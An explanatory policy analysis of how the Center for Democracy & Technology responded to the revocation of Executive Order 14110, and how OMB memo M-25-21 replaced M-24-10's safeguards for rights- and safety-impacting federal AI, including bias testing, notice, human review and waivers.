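# The Center for Democracy & Technology on the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the federal AI guidance that replaced it

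## What the revocation ended and what it left in force

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The detailed rules on how federal agencies may use AI were in a separate memo, M-24-10, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos bind federal agencies. The revocation did not cancel the memo, which stayed in force until OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025.

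The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology, defended the work agencies had done under the order and argued for keeping the safeguards on government use of AI. Those safeguards had a different legal basis from the rest of the order, so they ended on a different day.

### What the order did

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), runs to 36 pages, most of them tasks for federal agencies. In Section 4.2, the part that most directly affected private companies, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose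 a serious security risk, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers had to report their training runs, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behavior. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

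Executive Order 14110 required the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, and the Secretary of Labor to publish guidance on discrimination in AI hiring tools for federal contractors. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use to run its public benefits programs, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Agriculture had to write similar guidance for the benefits programs it oversees.

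Section 10.1(b) of the order led to M-24-10 by giving OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. The guidance was to require a chief AI officer at each agency, list the uses that OMB would presume to affect rights or safety, and set "minimum risk-management practices" for those uses. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order, received 208 written comments, and issued the final memo on 28 March 2024, the 150th day.

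The order was only one of three sources for the memo. According to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), the other two were the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which both directed OMB to write guidance for agencies. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to the memo while working in the Biden White House. During the comment period, one commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), citing both statutes and its long-standing authority over federal information technology. The statutes and that authority remained after Trump revoked the order. But the specific requirement for minimum practices for uses affecting rights or safety came from the order, so a later OMB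 director had a good deal of room to rewrite them.

### How M-24-10 worked

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to score disability claims, and its staff approve or deny each claim largely on the score. The agency first has to determine whether the model counts as AI under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The memo's definition includes a model that learned from past claims, however simple, but excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Including simple models matters because agencies use them for important purposes. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs risk score for patients that uses logistic regression, a decades-old technique. AI that forms part of a national security system is exempt, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum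 practices.

The agency then has to decide whether its use is rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity, where the decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of three things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, including access to education, housing, credit and employment
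- access to critical government resources or services

AI counts as safety-impacting when its output triggers an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The claims model is rights-impacting because its score is the main basis for a denial, which cuts a person off from a government benefit.

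OMB did not define "principal basis", so an agency could dispute whether its AI met that test. If the model only sorted claims into a queue and an examiner then decided each one from the file, the agency might reasonably say that the score was not a principal basis for any decision. But an appendix to the memo also lists uses that are presumed to affect safety or rights, with 14 entries for each. They include controlling electrical grids, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, screening tenants and screening job applicants. The rights list also covers deciding who is eligible for critical government services and detecting fraud in them. The presumption has a looser test than the definition, since it applies if the AI will "control or significantly influence" the outcome. If the order of the queue had that effect, the presumption would apply.

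The agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, but had to do so personally and with a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary with the reasons, as far as law and government policy allowed.

Nine minimum practices applied to both categories, and the agency had to complete three of them before using the tool. First, it had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit (such as shorter waits for claimants), the risks, and the quality and origin of the data. Second, it had to test the model in conditions as close as possible to real ones. If the vendor would not share the code, the agency had to test the model another way, such as by running test claims through it and studying the scores. Third, an office not directly involved in developing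 the model had to review the assessment and the test results.

The other six applied for as long as the agency used the tool. The agency had to monitor the model for declining performance, and people had to review its risks at least once a year and after any significant change, testing it again each time. The agency also had to reduce new risks as they appeared and train the examiners, in particular against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It had to identify decisions the AI was not allowed to make without additional human oversight. It had to describe the tool in plain language in its use case inventory, the public list of AI uses that each agency updates every year, and tell claimants that it was using AI.

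Agencies using rights-impacting AI had to follow six further practices, which were the closest to a civil liberties group's concerns. The most demanding dealt with discrimination. Our imagined agency would have to record whether the model used data on race, age or another protected characteristic, and check whether other data in the file, such as a postal code, could stand in for one. It would have to compare the model's accuracy across demographic groups and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that reduced equity. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions, consistent with applicable law. A second practice required the agency to keep checking for discrimination throughout the life of the tool, and a third required it to consult affected communities.

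The remaining three requirements protected individual claimants. An agency had to notify people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision, such as a denial of benefits. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on the right to appeal. Agencies also had to give claimants timely human consideration if they contested the result, and a convenient way to opt out of the AI. OMB required the human consideration and the opt-out only "where practicable", and it did not require an opt-out for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks or in criminal investigations. It created no new right to an explanation, so agencies only had to meet duties to explain that already existed in other law.

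### Waivers and the December deadline

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the practices. After that, they had to stop using any covered AI that did not comply, unless they had arranged one of two kinds of exception.

An agency could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year for a particular use if it applied before 15 October 2024 and explained how it would limit the risks in the meantime. Its chief AI officer could also waive one or more practices for a particular system by finding in writing that applying them would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report a waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval. Our benefits agency, for example, might have waived the opt-out on the ground that a parallel manual process would impose undue hardship,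 which the memo expressly allowed.

Several commenters on the draft thought this left too much to the officer's discretion, and some wanted no waivers at all. OMB kept the waiver power but added two requirements. The officer had to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and the agency had to publish a summary and justification of each one. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agency budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance.

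The duty to stop was strict as written, but the executive branch was responsible for enforcing it. OMB stated in M-24-10 that the memo created no rights or obligations for the public. A claimant whose agency had skipped the bias test could therefore not bring a claim under the memo, but could still rely on due process or nondiscrimination law.

### From the revocation to the replacement

The practices had been mandatory for 50 days when Trump took office. That day he signed Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked Executive Order 14110 in one line, section 2(ggg). It revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in all, by Trump's count in his March order, the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

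M-24-10 is not on the list. The revocation on 20 January ended the president's instructions to Commerce to collect reports from developers and to other agencies to finish their remaining tasks. It did not end guidance that agencies had already issued. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, a Brookings analysis, makes the same distinction between the order, which the repeal nullified, and the actions taken under it, which the repeal did not address. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force, but Trump told the directors of two White House policy councils to review all actions taken under the order and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

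After 20 January, the memo's equity provisions had weaker support than its rules on testing, though its wording had not changed. OMB had taken the memo's definitions of "equity", "algorithmic discrimination" and "underserved communities" from Executive Order 14091, a Biden order on racial equity, which Trump also revoked that day, in section 2(bbb) of the White House text. In the same document, Trump told agency heads to take immediate steps to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

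Executive Order 14148 contains no reasons specific to AI. Its opening section is about diversity programs, the border and climate policy. The reasons came on 23 January, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which appears in the Federal Register (2025) under the title *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Trump described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), was blunter. It called Biden's order dangerous and objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The burdens on companies, in the administration's view, would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead.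 (The fact sheet also credits the 23 January order with the revocation, which had happened three days earlier.)

The complaint about burdens on companies fits the reporting duties in section 4.2 much better than it fits M-24-10, which bound agencies and affected developers mainly when they wanted to sell to the government. The complaint about ideology does apply to the memo, because OMB had asked agencies to correct disparities that reduced equity as well as those that broke the law. The White House gave one general reason for revising the OMB memos, that doing so would remove "harmful barriers to America's AI leadership".

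In section 5(b) of the new order, as published in the Federal Register, Trump gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI, M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The instruction to revise M-24-10 implies that it was still in force. Section 5(a) added some uncertainty. Where officials found that an action taken under Biden's order stood in the way of the new policy and could not change it at once, they were to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed. For M-24-10 that would have meant waivers, which still required the written finding about risks or critical operations.

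OMB's replacement memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), is dated 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. Its first page says that it "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10. OMB could hardly have withdrawn the old memo without a successor, because the AI in Government Act required it to issue such guidance, according to a footnote in M-25-21. M-24-10 had remained in force for 73 days after the order was revoked, and its minimum practices had been mandatory for about four months.

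## What CDT said in January 2025 and what it wanted kept

CDT's president and chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, responded for the group to the revocation in a statement, remarks to the press and a letter to supporters.

CDT gave the statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, which reported it as criticism of the repeal. Most of it defends the agencies' work. Givens said agencies had put significant time into guidance that supported the use of AI "while respecting people's rights and safety". According to Givens, that work followed bipartisan interest in Congress and was "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term. Givens added that it was in everyone's interest to keep adopting AI responsibly, "with or without the Order in effect".

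Givens went further in remarks published in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. She said that agencies had written their reports and recommendations, that anyone could now build on them, and that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, agencies had essentially finished the order's tasks, and the repeal alone had little substantive impact. This is true of the reports and guidance, but the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on an ongoing basis, and that requirement ended on 20 January.

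In *What We've Learned in the Last Week*, Givens (2025) told supporters on 27 January that the administration had chosen to "review and revise, rather than scrap altogether" OMB's guidance on agency use of AI and a separate national security memorandum. CDT was arguing for keeping both. It also wanted to preserve the work on AI testing and risk management at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops voluntary technical standards. Givens called all of this "common-sense, basic foundations". The letter's strongest language is about other events. Givens wrote that CDT had "immediately raised the alarm" when the administration demanded the resignation of the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that guards against abuses of surveillance powers. Givens also called Meta's new content moderation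 policy "stunning".

Givens did not say in any of these texts that M-24-10 or civil rights protections had been lost. That was accurate, because the memo was still in force, and probably also tactical. Givens wanted to persuade the administration that it could keep the rules without giving up anything Trump had wanted in his first term, and loud condemnation would have made that harder.

### How other groups reacted

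Other critics were much harsher. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, spoke for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she called the repeal "self-defeating for our country and dangerous for our people and the world" and described it as payback to Silicon Valley billionaires.

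Nicole Gill, who runs a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, was more specific in Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025). Gill listed protections against AI discrimination in housing and criminal justice and against unsafe AI in health care, then said, "With this order gone, these protections disappear." That was wrong at the time for AI that federal agencies used themselves, because M-24-10 covered tenant screening, policing and diagnosis and still bound the agencies. Gill was more accurate about the developers of large models, who no longer had to report the results of their security tests.

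The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, responded on 31 January. EPIC (2025) called the removal of the safeguards "irresponsible" and argued that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI, while there was plenty that existing systems did harm. (EPIC made the same mistake as the White House fact sheet and credited the revocation to the order of 23 January.)

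Nik Marda, a former official in Biden's science office, made the criticism closest to CDT's concerns in Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). Trump had mentioned civil rights and civil liberties in a first-term order on AI but not in the new one. To Marda, this looked like "an attempt to strip all the civil rights protections out" of the government's own use of AI, and a significant departure from Trump's earlier policy. Givens cited the same first-term policy as a reason for continuity.

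Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the repeal in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025) as "a good start to rolling back that dangerous framework". Cochrane objected that Biden had given agencies closed-door access to the most powerful models, which let officials press developers to change them before release. Cochrane considered this a form of censorship. That objection is irrelevant to whether a benefits agency should test its own software. In the same article, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called Biden's rules vague and burdensome but thought some monitoring of the top AI labs was essential for national security. Neither discussed the rules CDT most wanted to keep.

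### What CDT asked for while OMB was drafting the memo

CDT had supported those rules since the draft. It filed its comments on 5 December 2023, the last day of the comment period (CDT, 2023). It commended OMB for requiring impact assessments, human consideration and notice, and for adding discrimination checks, opt-outs and consultation where AI affected people's rights. It also asked OMB to make much of this stricter.

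Much of the detail was about bias. Agencies often don't know the race of the people in their data, which they need to know to find out whether a model treats racial groups differently. CDT cited a review in which 21 of 25 agencies saw their lack of demographic data as an obstacle to their equity plans. It suggested that OMB advise agencies on when to estimate race from surnames and places of residence, a statistical technique lenders and regulators already had experience with. It also wanted OMB to consider requiring agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", meaning a model that is equally accurate but produces smaller disparities. Developers normally compare several models before choosing one, so CDT expected the search to cost little.

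CDT also worried that waivers would tempt agencies to skip the safeguards. It asked for a strong presumption against waivers and pointed to administrative law, where courts have refused to let agencies bypass rulemaking procedures just to meet efficiency goals. It wanted agencies to publish each waiver with an explanation and OMB to review the waivers every year. OMB partly followed these recommendations in the final memo but left waiver decisions with each agency's own chief AI officer.

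The draft memo did not cover federal grants, although local housing authorities had used grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to buy surveillance cameras, then used the cameras to monitor and discipline tenants. CDT wanted chief AI officers to manage such risks. It also wanted OMB to add immigration enforcement, public housing and interference with union organizing to the list of uses presumed to affect rights. It thought agencies should have to compare the expected benefit of every covered use with that of an option without AI.

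In January 2024 CDT and eight other groups condensed their separate comments into one list, CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, with each request credited to the groups that made it. Only EPIC had asked OMB to prohibit the riskiest uses, such as emotion recognition and facial recognition that searches for one face among many. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three others had asked for a requirement to explain decisions. CDT's requests were mostly about procedure: better inventories, guidance on bias, tighter rules on waivers and more careful purchasing. CDT seems to have accepted that agencies would use AI for sensitive purposes, and wanted procedures strong enough to catch the harmful uses.

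### The six practices of March 2025

On 14 March 2025, ten days before OMB's deadline for revising the memo, CDT set out its position again. The occasion was a public consultation on the AI Action Plan, a national strategy that Trump had ordered on 23 January. CDT (2025) recommended six practices for federal agencies:

- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** Agencies should identify high-risk uses, including those that significantly affect people's privacy, safety, liberty or legal rights, and apply stronger safeguards to them.
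- **Testing and evaluation.** Agencies should test systems before and after deployment, including for bias based on protected characteristics.
- **Centralized governance and oversight.** The administration should keep and expand the network of chief AI officers, their interagency council and the agencies' AI governance boards.
- **Privacy and security.** Agencies should apply existing requirements, such as privacy impact assessments, and guard against new risks such as leaks of sensitive data.
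- **Public engagement.** Agencies should seek views through hearings, comment periods and direct consultation with affected communities.
- **Transparency and disclosure.** Agencies should build on their public inventories and give people notice and a way to appeal when AI affects them in a high-risk setting.

Most of this was already in M-24-10, but CDT now argued for it differently. Its section on agency use did not mention the memo or Biden's order, or use the word "equity", which is frequent in the 2023 comments. CDT presented bias partly as a problem of effectiveness, saying that a biased policing tool can make investigators waste time on the wrong suspect and, at worst, deprive an innocent person of their liberty. It also warned against spending taxpayers' money on "snake oil" that does not work.

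The list was also shorter than what CDT had supported in 2023, omitting opt-outs, the search for less discriminatory models and an explicit duty to stop using a tool that fails its tests. CDT did want prosecutors to tell defendants, as a matter of due process, when AI had produced evidence or a lead in their case. In this respect it asked for more than M-24-10 had spelled out.

CDT asked the administration to apply the six practices to AI it was already using, above all at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), its new cost-cutting team. CDT also wanted NIST to keep developing voluntary standards and to cover both the danger of AI-assisted weapons and present harms such as discrimination and tools that do not work.

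Eight days earlier, thirteen groups, including the ACLU but not CDT, had made a more direct request in a letter to OMB's director. The letter named M-24-10 and asked OMB to keep the memo's inventories and minimum practices (ACLU, 2025).

### How far the rules went back to Trump's first term

CDT based much of its March case on two orders from Trump's first term. The older one, *Executive Order 13859* (2019), offers little support for rules on how agencies use AI. It is mainly about research, data, technical standards and training. In it, Trump also told OMB to write guidance on regulating AI in the private sector, which OMB issued in 2020 as memo M-21-06. Trump named the protection of "civil liberties, privacy, and American values" as a goal, but the order does not mention civil rights and sets no detailed rules for agencies' own use of AI.

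The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) is a much better precedent, and it shows that the idea that an agency should fix unsuitable AI or stop using it did come from Trump. He signed the order on 3 December, and it required agencies to follow nine principles. Among other things, their AI had to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, and its benefits had to significantly outweigh its risks. Each agency had to publish an inventory of its AI uses every year and check them against the order. If a use fell short, the agency had 120 days after completing the inventory to plan how to fix or retire it, and was to "strive" to carry out the plan within a further 180 days, as far as its resources allowed.

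The table compares the order with M-24-10 on each of CDT's six practices.

| CDT's practice | Already in Executive Order 13960 | What M-24-10 added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Benefits must significantly outweigh risks | Separate categories for risky uses, with written impact assessments |
| Testing | Regular tests against the nine principles | Realistic tests before use, independent review and comparisons across demographic groups |
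| Governance | A responsible official at each agency | A chief AI officer who decides on waivers and reports them to OMB |
| Privacy and security | General principles on both | Extra safeguards for uses with significant effects on privacy |
| Public engagement | Public input on OMB's future guidance | Consultation with communities that a particular use affects |
| Transparency | Annual public inventories | Notice of adverse decisions, with human reconsideration where practicable |

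The difference matters most to the person a decision affects. Under Trump's 2020 order alone, the benefits agency in the earlier example would have had to list its claims model, make sure it was accurate and monitor it. The agency would not have had to compare the model's accuracy across racial groups, tell claimants when AI had led to a denial or offer them a human review.

Congress filled part of this gap. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, as the ACLU letter quotes it, OMB must identify best practices for "mitigating any discriminatory impact or bias". The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made the inventories a legal requirement. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, Congress also told OMB to consider the principles of Trump's 2020 order when writing its guidance. The ACLU and its co-signers were right that federal law mandated the inventories, but they went too far in concluding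 that it also mandated the minimum practices, because a duty to identify best practices leaves OMB to decide which of them agencies must follow. Notice and appeal also had bipartisan support. According to CDT, a House task force on AI recommended them in 2024, but that recommendation was not binding.

CDT's 2023 comments also included evidence that the first-term rules had not worked well by themselves. The most concrete duty in the 2020 order was to publish an inventory of AI uses. Stanford researchers who examined 220 agencies found that three out of four of those potentially required to publish one had not done so. Some may have had no AI to report, but even among 49 agencies with publicly known uses, nearly half had published nothing. When CDT looked at the published inventories in the summer of 2023, it found many entries too vague to show what a tool was for or whom it might affect.

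CDT's appeal to Trump's record was strongest for inventories, monitoring and the general duty to weigh risks, and weakest for the protections individuals would notice most. OMB could follow every principle in the 2020 order and still drop notice, human review and demographic testing.

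## The April 2025 replacement and CDT's reading of it

M-25-21 follows M-24-10 closely. Agencies still have to identify their riskiest uses of AI, apply minimum practices to them and stop using AI that does not comply. They also need a chief AI officer and a public inventory, as before. By Friedler and Selbst's count, OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to about 9,700. Some cuts removed only explanation, but others removed safeguards, especially on discrimination and on notice to the people affected.

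| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered uses | Two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category, high-impact |
| Presumption for listed uses | Applies if the AI will "control or significantly influence" the outcome | Applies if the AI serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Minimum practices | Nine for all covered uses, plus six for rights-impacting uses | Seven for all covered uses |
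| Discrimination | Compare accuracy across groups, check for stand-ins for race or age, correct disparities | Describe data on protected classes and likely effects on civil rights, monitor for violations of law |
| Notice to individuals | When they deal with a service that relies on AI, and when AI leads to an adverse decision | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Human review | Where practicable, for rights-impacting uses | When appropriate, for all high-impact uses |
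| Opt-out | Where practicable, for rights-impacting uses | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, reports to OMB and recertifies yearly; agency publishes a summary | The same |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

### Which uses need safeguards

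OMB built the definition of high-impact AI almost entirely from the two older definitions but dropped harm to the climate and the environment. The AI's output must still serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety.

OMB again left "principal basis" undefined but added two explanations. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards by having an employee sign off. AI can also be part of a process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output does not serve as a principal basis for the decision.

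The bigger change is in the list of presumed uses. In the earlier example of the benefits agency, the presumption in M-24-10 could cover even a model that only sorted claims into a queue. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the model is a principal basis for a decision, which is the point in dispute. The list now determines whether a type of decision is important enough to need safeguards, but no longer helps determine whether the AI plays a large enough part in that decision.

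M-25-21 also makes it easier for an agency to exclude a listed use. The chief AI officer no longer has to make the decision. "An appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The main text requires agencies to show OMB the decision only on request, although a table at the end lists these decisions among the things agencies must report to OMB. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each decision with the reasons. But an agency could argue that its AI is not a principal basis for anything, so the presumption never applied and there is no decision to publish.

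OMB also merged the two lists of presumed uses and cut them from 28 entries to 15. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* pointed out that the new list omits election integrity and the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent. Friedler and Selbst note that it also omits a wide range of uses in education. A comparison of the two texts shows other omissions, including emotion detection, tenant screening and recommendations about child custody. The entry on employment now covers only federal jobs. OMB kept access to public housing on the list but dropped the monitoring of its tenants, the problem CDT had raised in 2023.

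Despite these omissions from the list, the definition of high-impact AI still includes housing and education, so AI that serves as a principal basis for rejecting a tenant is still high-impact. The agency has to reach that conclusion from the definition rather than the list.

### Which safeguards survived

The seven remaining practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, human review and appeals, and public feedback. Independent review is now part of the impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool must identify any concerns or gaps, and the agency must share the reviewer's comments with the official who accepts the risk. That official then signs the assessment, a new requirement that makes a named person responsible. But OMB told agencies to give this job to officials at the "lowest appropriate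 level" and encouraged them to choose people accountable for the program's results, so the manager who wants the tool may also be the one who accepts its risks.

OMB loosened some of the remaining practices. M-24-10 told agencies not to use a tool unless tests showed that it would achieve its expected benefits, and unless those benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. M-25-21 omits both instructions, although agencies must still stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. It also replaced human review at least once a year with "periodic" human review "where feasible".

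The largest loss is in protections against discrimination. Under M-25-21, the benefits agency would have to describe any data in its model on race, age or other protected characteristics, and any measures it planned against harms such as unlawful discrimination. It would also have to document the model's potential effects on civil rights and monitor for effects that might break civil rights law. It would no longer have to compare the model's accuracy across demographic groups or check whether a postal code was standing in for race, though in practice it could hardly detect discrimination without some such comparison.

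A small change in wording suggests the same thing. In M-24-10, OMB's list of sources of AI risk included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". The new list refers only to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". A model that never uses race but wrongly rejects far more Black applicants than white ones clearly fits the old wording, but an agency could argue that the new wording doesn't cover it.

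OMB dropped both duties to notify individuals. The benefits agency no longer has to tell claimants that it uses AI, or that AI led to a denial. This also weakens the right to human review, because claimants who don't know that a model scored their file have less reason to ask a person to check the score. The review requirement became somewhat broader, since it now covers all high-impact AI, including uses that M-24-10 treated only as safety matters.

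OMB replaced agencies' duty to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, with a duty to let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate. It still recommends methods such as surveys and public hearings, but no longer lists outreach to federal employee groups and unions. A community that an agency had to consult would hear about a tool while the agency was still designing it, but now the community has to find out about the tool by itself before it can send feedback.

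### Waivers, pilots and the new deadline

The waiver rules hardly changed. A chief AI officer can grant a waiver on the same two grounds as before. OMB had already required public disclosure of waivers in M-24-10, though Brookings reported it as a new requirement.

The exemption for pilot programs is new. An agency can skip the minimum practices if a pilot is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, give people notice and let them choose whether to take part. OMB set no maximum size or length. In M-24-10, OMB had encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, but its exemption for testing did not cover real-world use. Oddly, under the new rules, people in a small trial may get notice and an opt-out that people subject to the finished system are not entitled to.

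Chief AI officers are still responsible for overseeing compliance and tracking high-impact uses. Each large agency also keeps its AI governance board, which must still include officials responsible for civil rights and civil liberties but no longer needs one for equity.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. (Brookings gives 15 April because it misdates the memo.) M-24-10 had required them to stop using non-compliant AI in December 2024. FedScoop and Brookings both took the new deadline to cover shutting down such AI as well as the documentation. On that reading, a tool that had violated the old memo for four months could run for another year.

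### The purchasing memo

OMB's companion memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers the AI that agencies buy. Contracts must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices and let the agency monitor and evaluate the product regularly. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. Agencies must also guard against dependence on a single vendor and maximize their use of American-made AI. The rules apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and to contract renewals after that date. A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than M-25-21's "a principal basis" because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. The difference is probably a drafting error, since the same footnote adopts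 M-25-21's definition.

### CDT's response

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, gave the group's response to several news outlets. In a statement to FedScoop, he called it "encouraging" that the guidance told agencies to address the risks of AI. He said the guidance "on paper" "maintains core AI governance requirements", including governance structures and stronger risk management for high-risk systems, but that it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented". In a longer version of the statement, published in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented*, he said the "true test" would be how OMB works with all agencies, including DOGE, to carry out the requirements in a timely and transparent way.

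In an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anex-Ries described the similarities between the memos as a sign of growing consensus on good practice. Because the new memo was "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place", he said, agencies did not need to throw out their earlier work. He also thought the single category would be "significantly easier" for agencies, which now had only one determination to make.

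The texts support most of this. The governance structures and the duty to stop using non-compliant AI survived, and an agency that had followed M-24-10 could reuse its assessments and tests. A single category is also simpler, but the harder question is usually whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision, and combining the categories doesn't help answer it. OMB could also have simplified the rules without dropping safeguards, by applying the stricter rules for rights-impacting AI to the whole combined category, as it did with human review.

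"Core" is the most debatable word in the statement. In March, CDT had asked the administration for six practices, and M-25-21 requires risk assessment, testing, central governance and public inventories much as CDT wanted. But CDT had also asked for bias testing, direct consultation with affected communities, and notice when AI affects someone in a high-risk setting, and OMB removed or weakened all three. Anex-Ries did not mention those losses in the remarks these outlets published. CDT may have judged that agencies were more likely to follow rules both parties had endorsed, and that it was better to stress what remained.

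### Other readings of the memos

The White House presented the memos as a break with Biden. Its announcement, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, describes policies that "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". The White House also promised to maintain strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The emphasis on speed and American suppliers is new, but OMB reused so much of the old memo that "fundamentally" seems too strong.

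Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, also saw a break with the earlier policy, but considered it harmful. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Goodman (2025) argued that the administration "all but erases" that policy. The article compares the purchasing memo, M-25-22, with Biden's M-24-18, so it is not evidence that OMB abandoned the rules in M-24-10.

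Goodman mainly argues that Biden's OMB tried to use the government's buying power to make the whole market more trustworthy, and that Trump's OMB had little interest in doing so. The new memo partly supports this, since it doesn't require following NIST's framework for managing AI risk and leaves generative AI mostly to future "playbooks". But Goodman overstates the change in saying that the testing requirements for risky systems are gone, because contracts must still ensure compliance with the practices in M-25-21, including testing.

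Brookings came closest to CDT's view. It found the continuity between the old and new memos "more striking than the change" and expected agencies' investments in AI experts and oversight to remain useful. This is a fair account of the institutions but a less complete one of individual rights, because Brookings noted some of the uses missing from the new list but not the loss of notice, opt-outs and demographic testing.

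Writing for the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, Wildgen acknowledged in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* that the guidance reaffirms a commitment to trust, safety and fairness, but objected that it "leaves out critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency". The objection is accurate for bias testing and notice to individuals. The title is too strong, because agencies must still assess effects on civil rights and monitor for violations, and the public still gets inventories and summaries of waivers.

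Friedler and Selbst make the most careful comparison, though Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and so is not a neutral judge. They conclude that OMB kept much of that memo's structure and some of its civil rights orientation. They attribute the continuity partly to Trump's own 2020 order and the statutes behind the memos, and partly to the people involved. Lynne Parker, a senior official in the White House science office when OMB issued the new memo, had also worked there under Biden and in Trump's first term.

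Friedler and Selbst identify two main changes. By removing notice and opt-outs, OMB moved away from rights that individuals can use and toward general risk management by agencies. It also gave less priority to equity and bias, and removed both words from the text. Friedler and Selbst admit that some cuts could be simple editing, since merging the two categories made some passages redundant. But M-24-10 had told agencies to correct "harmful bias" as well as unlawful discrimination, and they think OMB probably narrowed this requirement on purpose.

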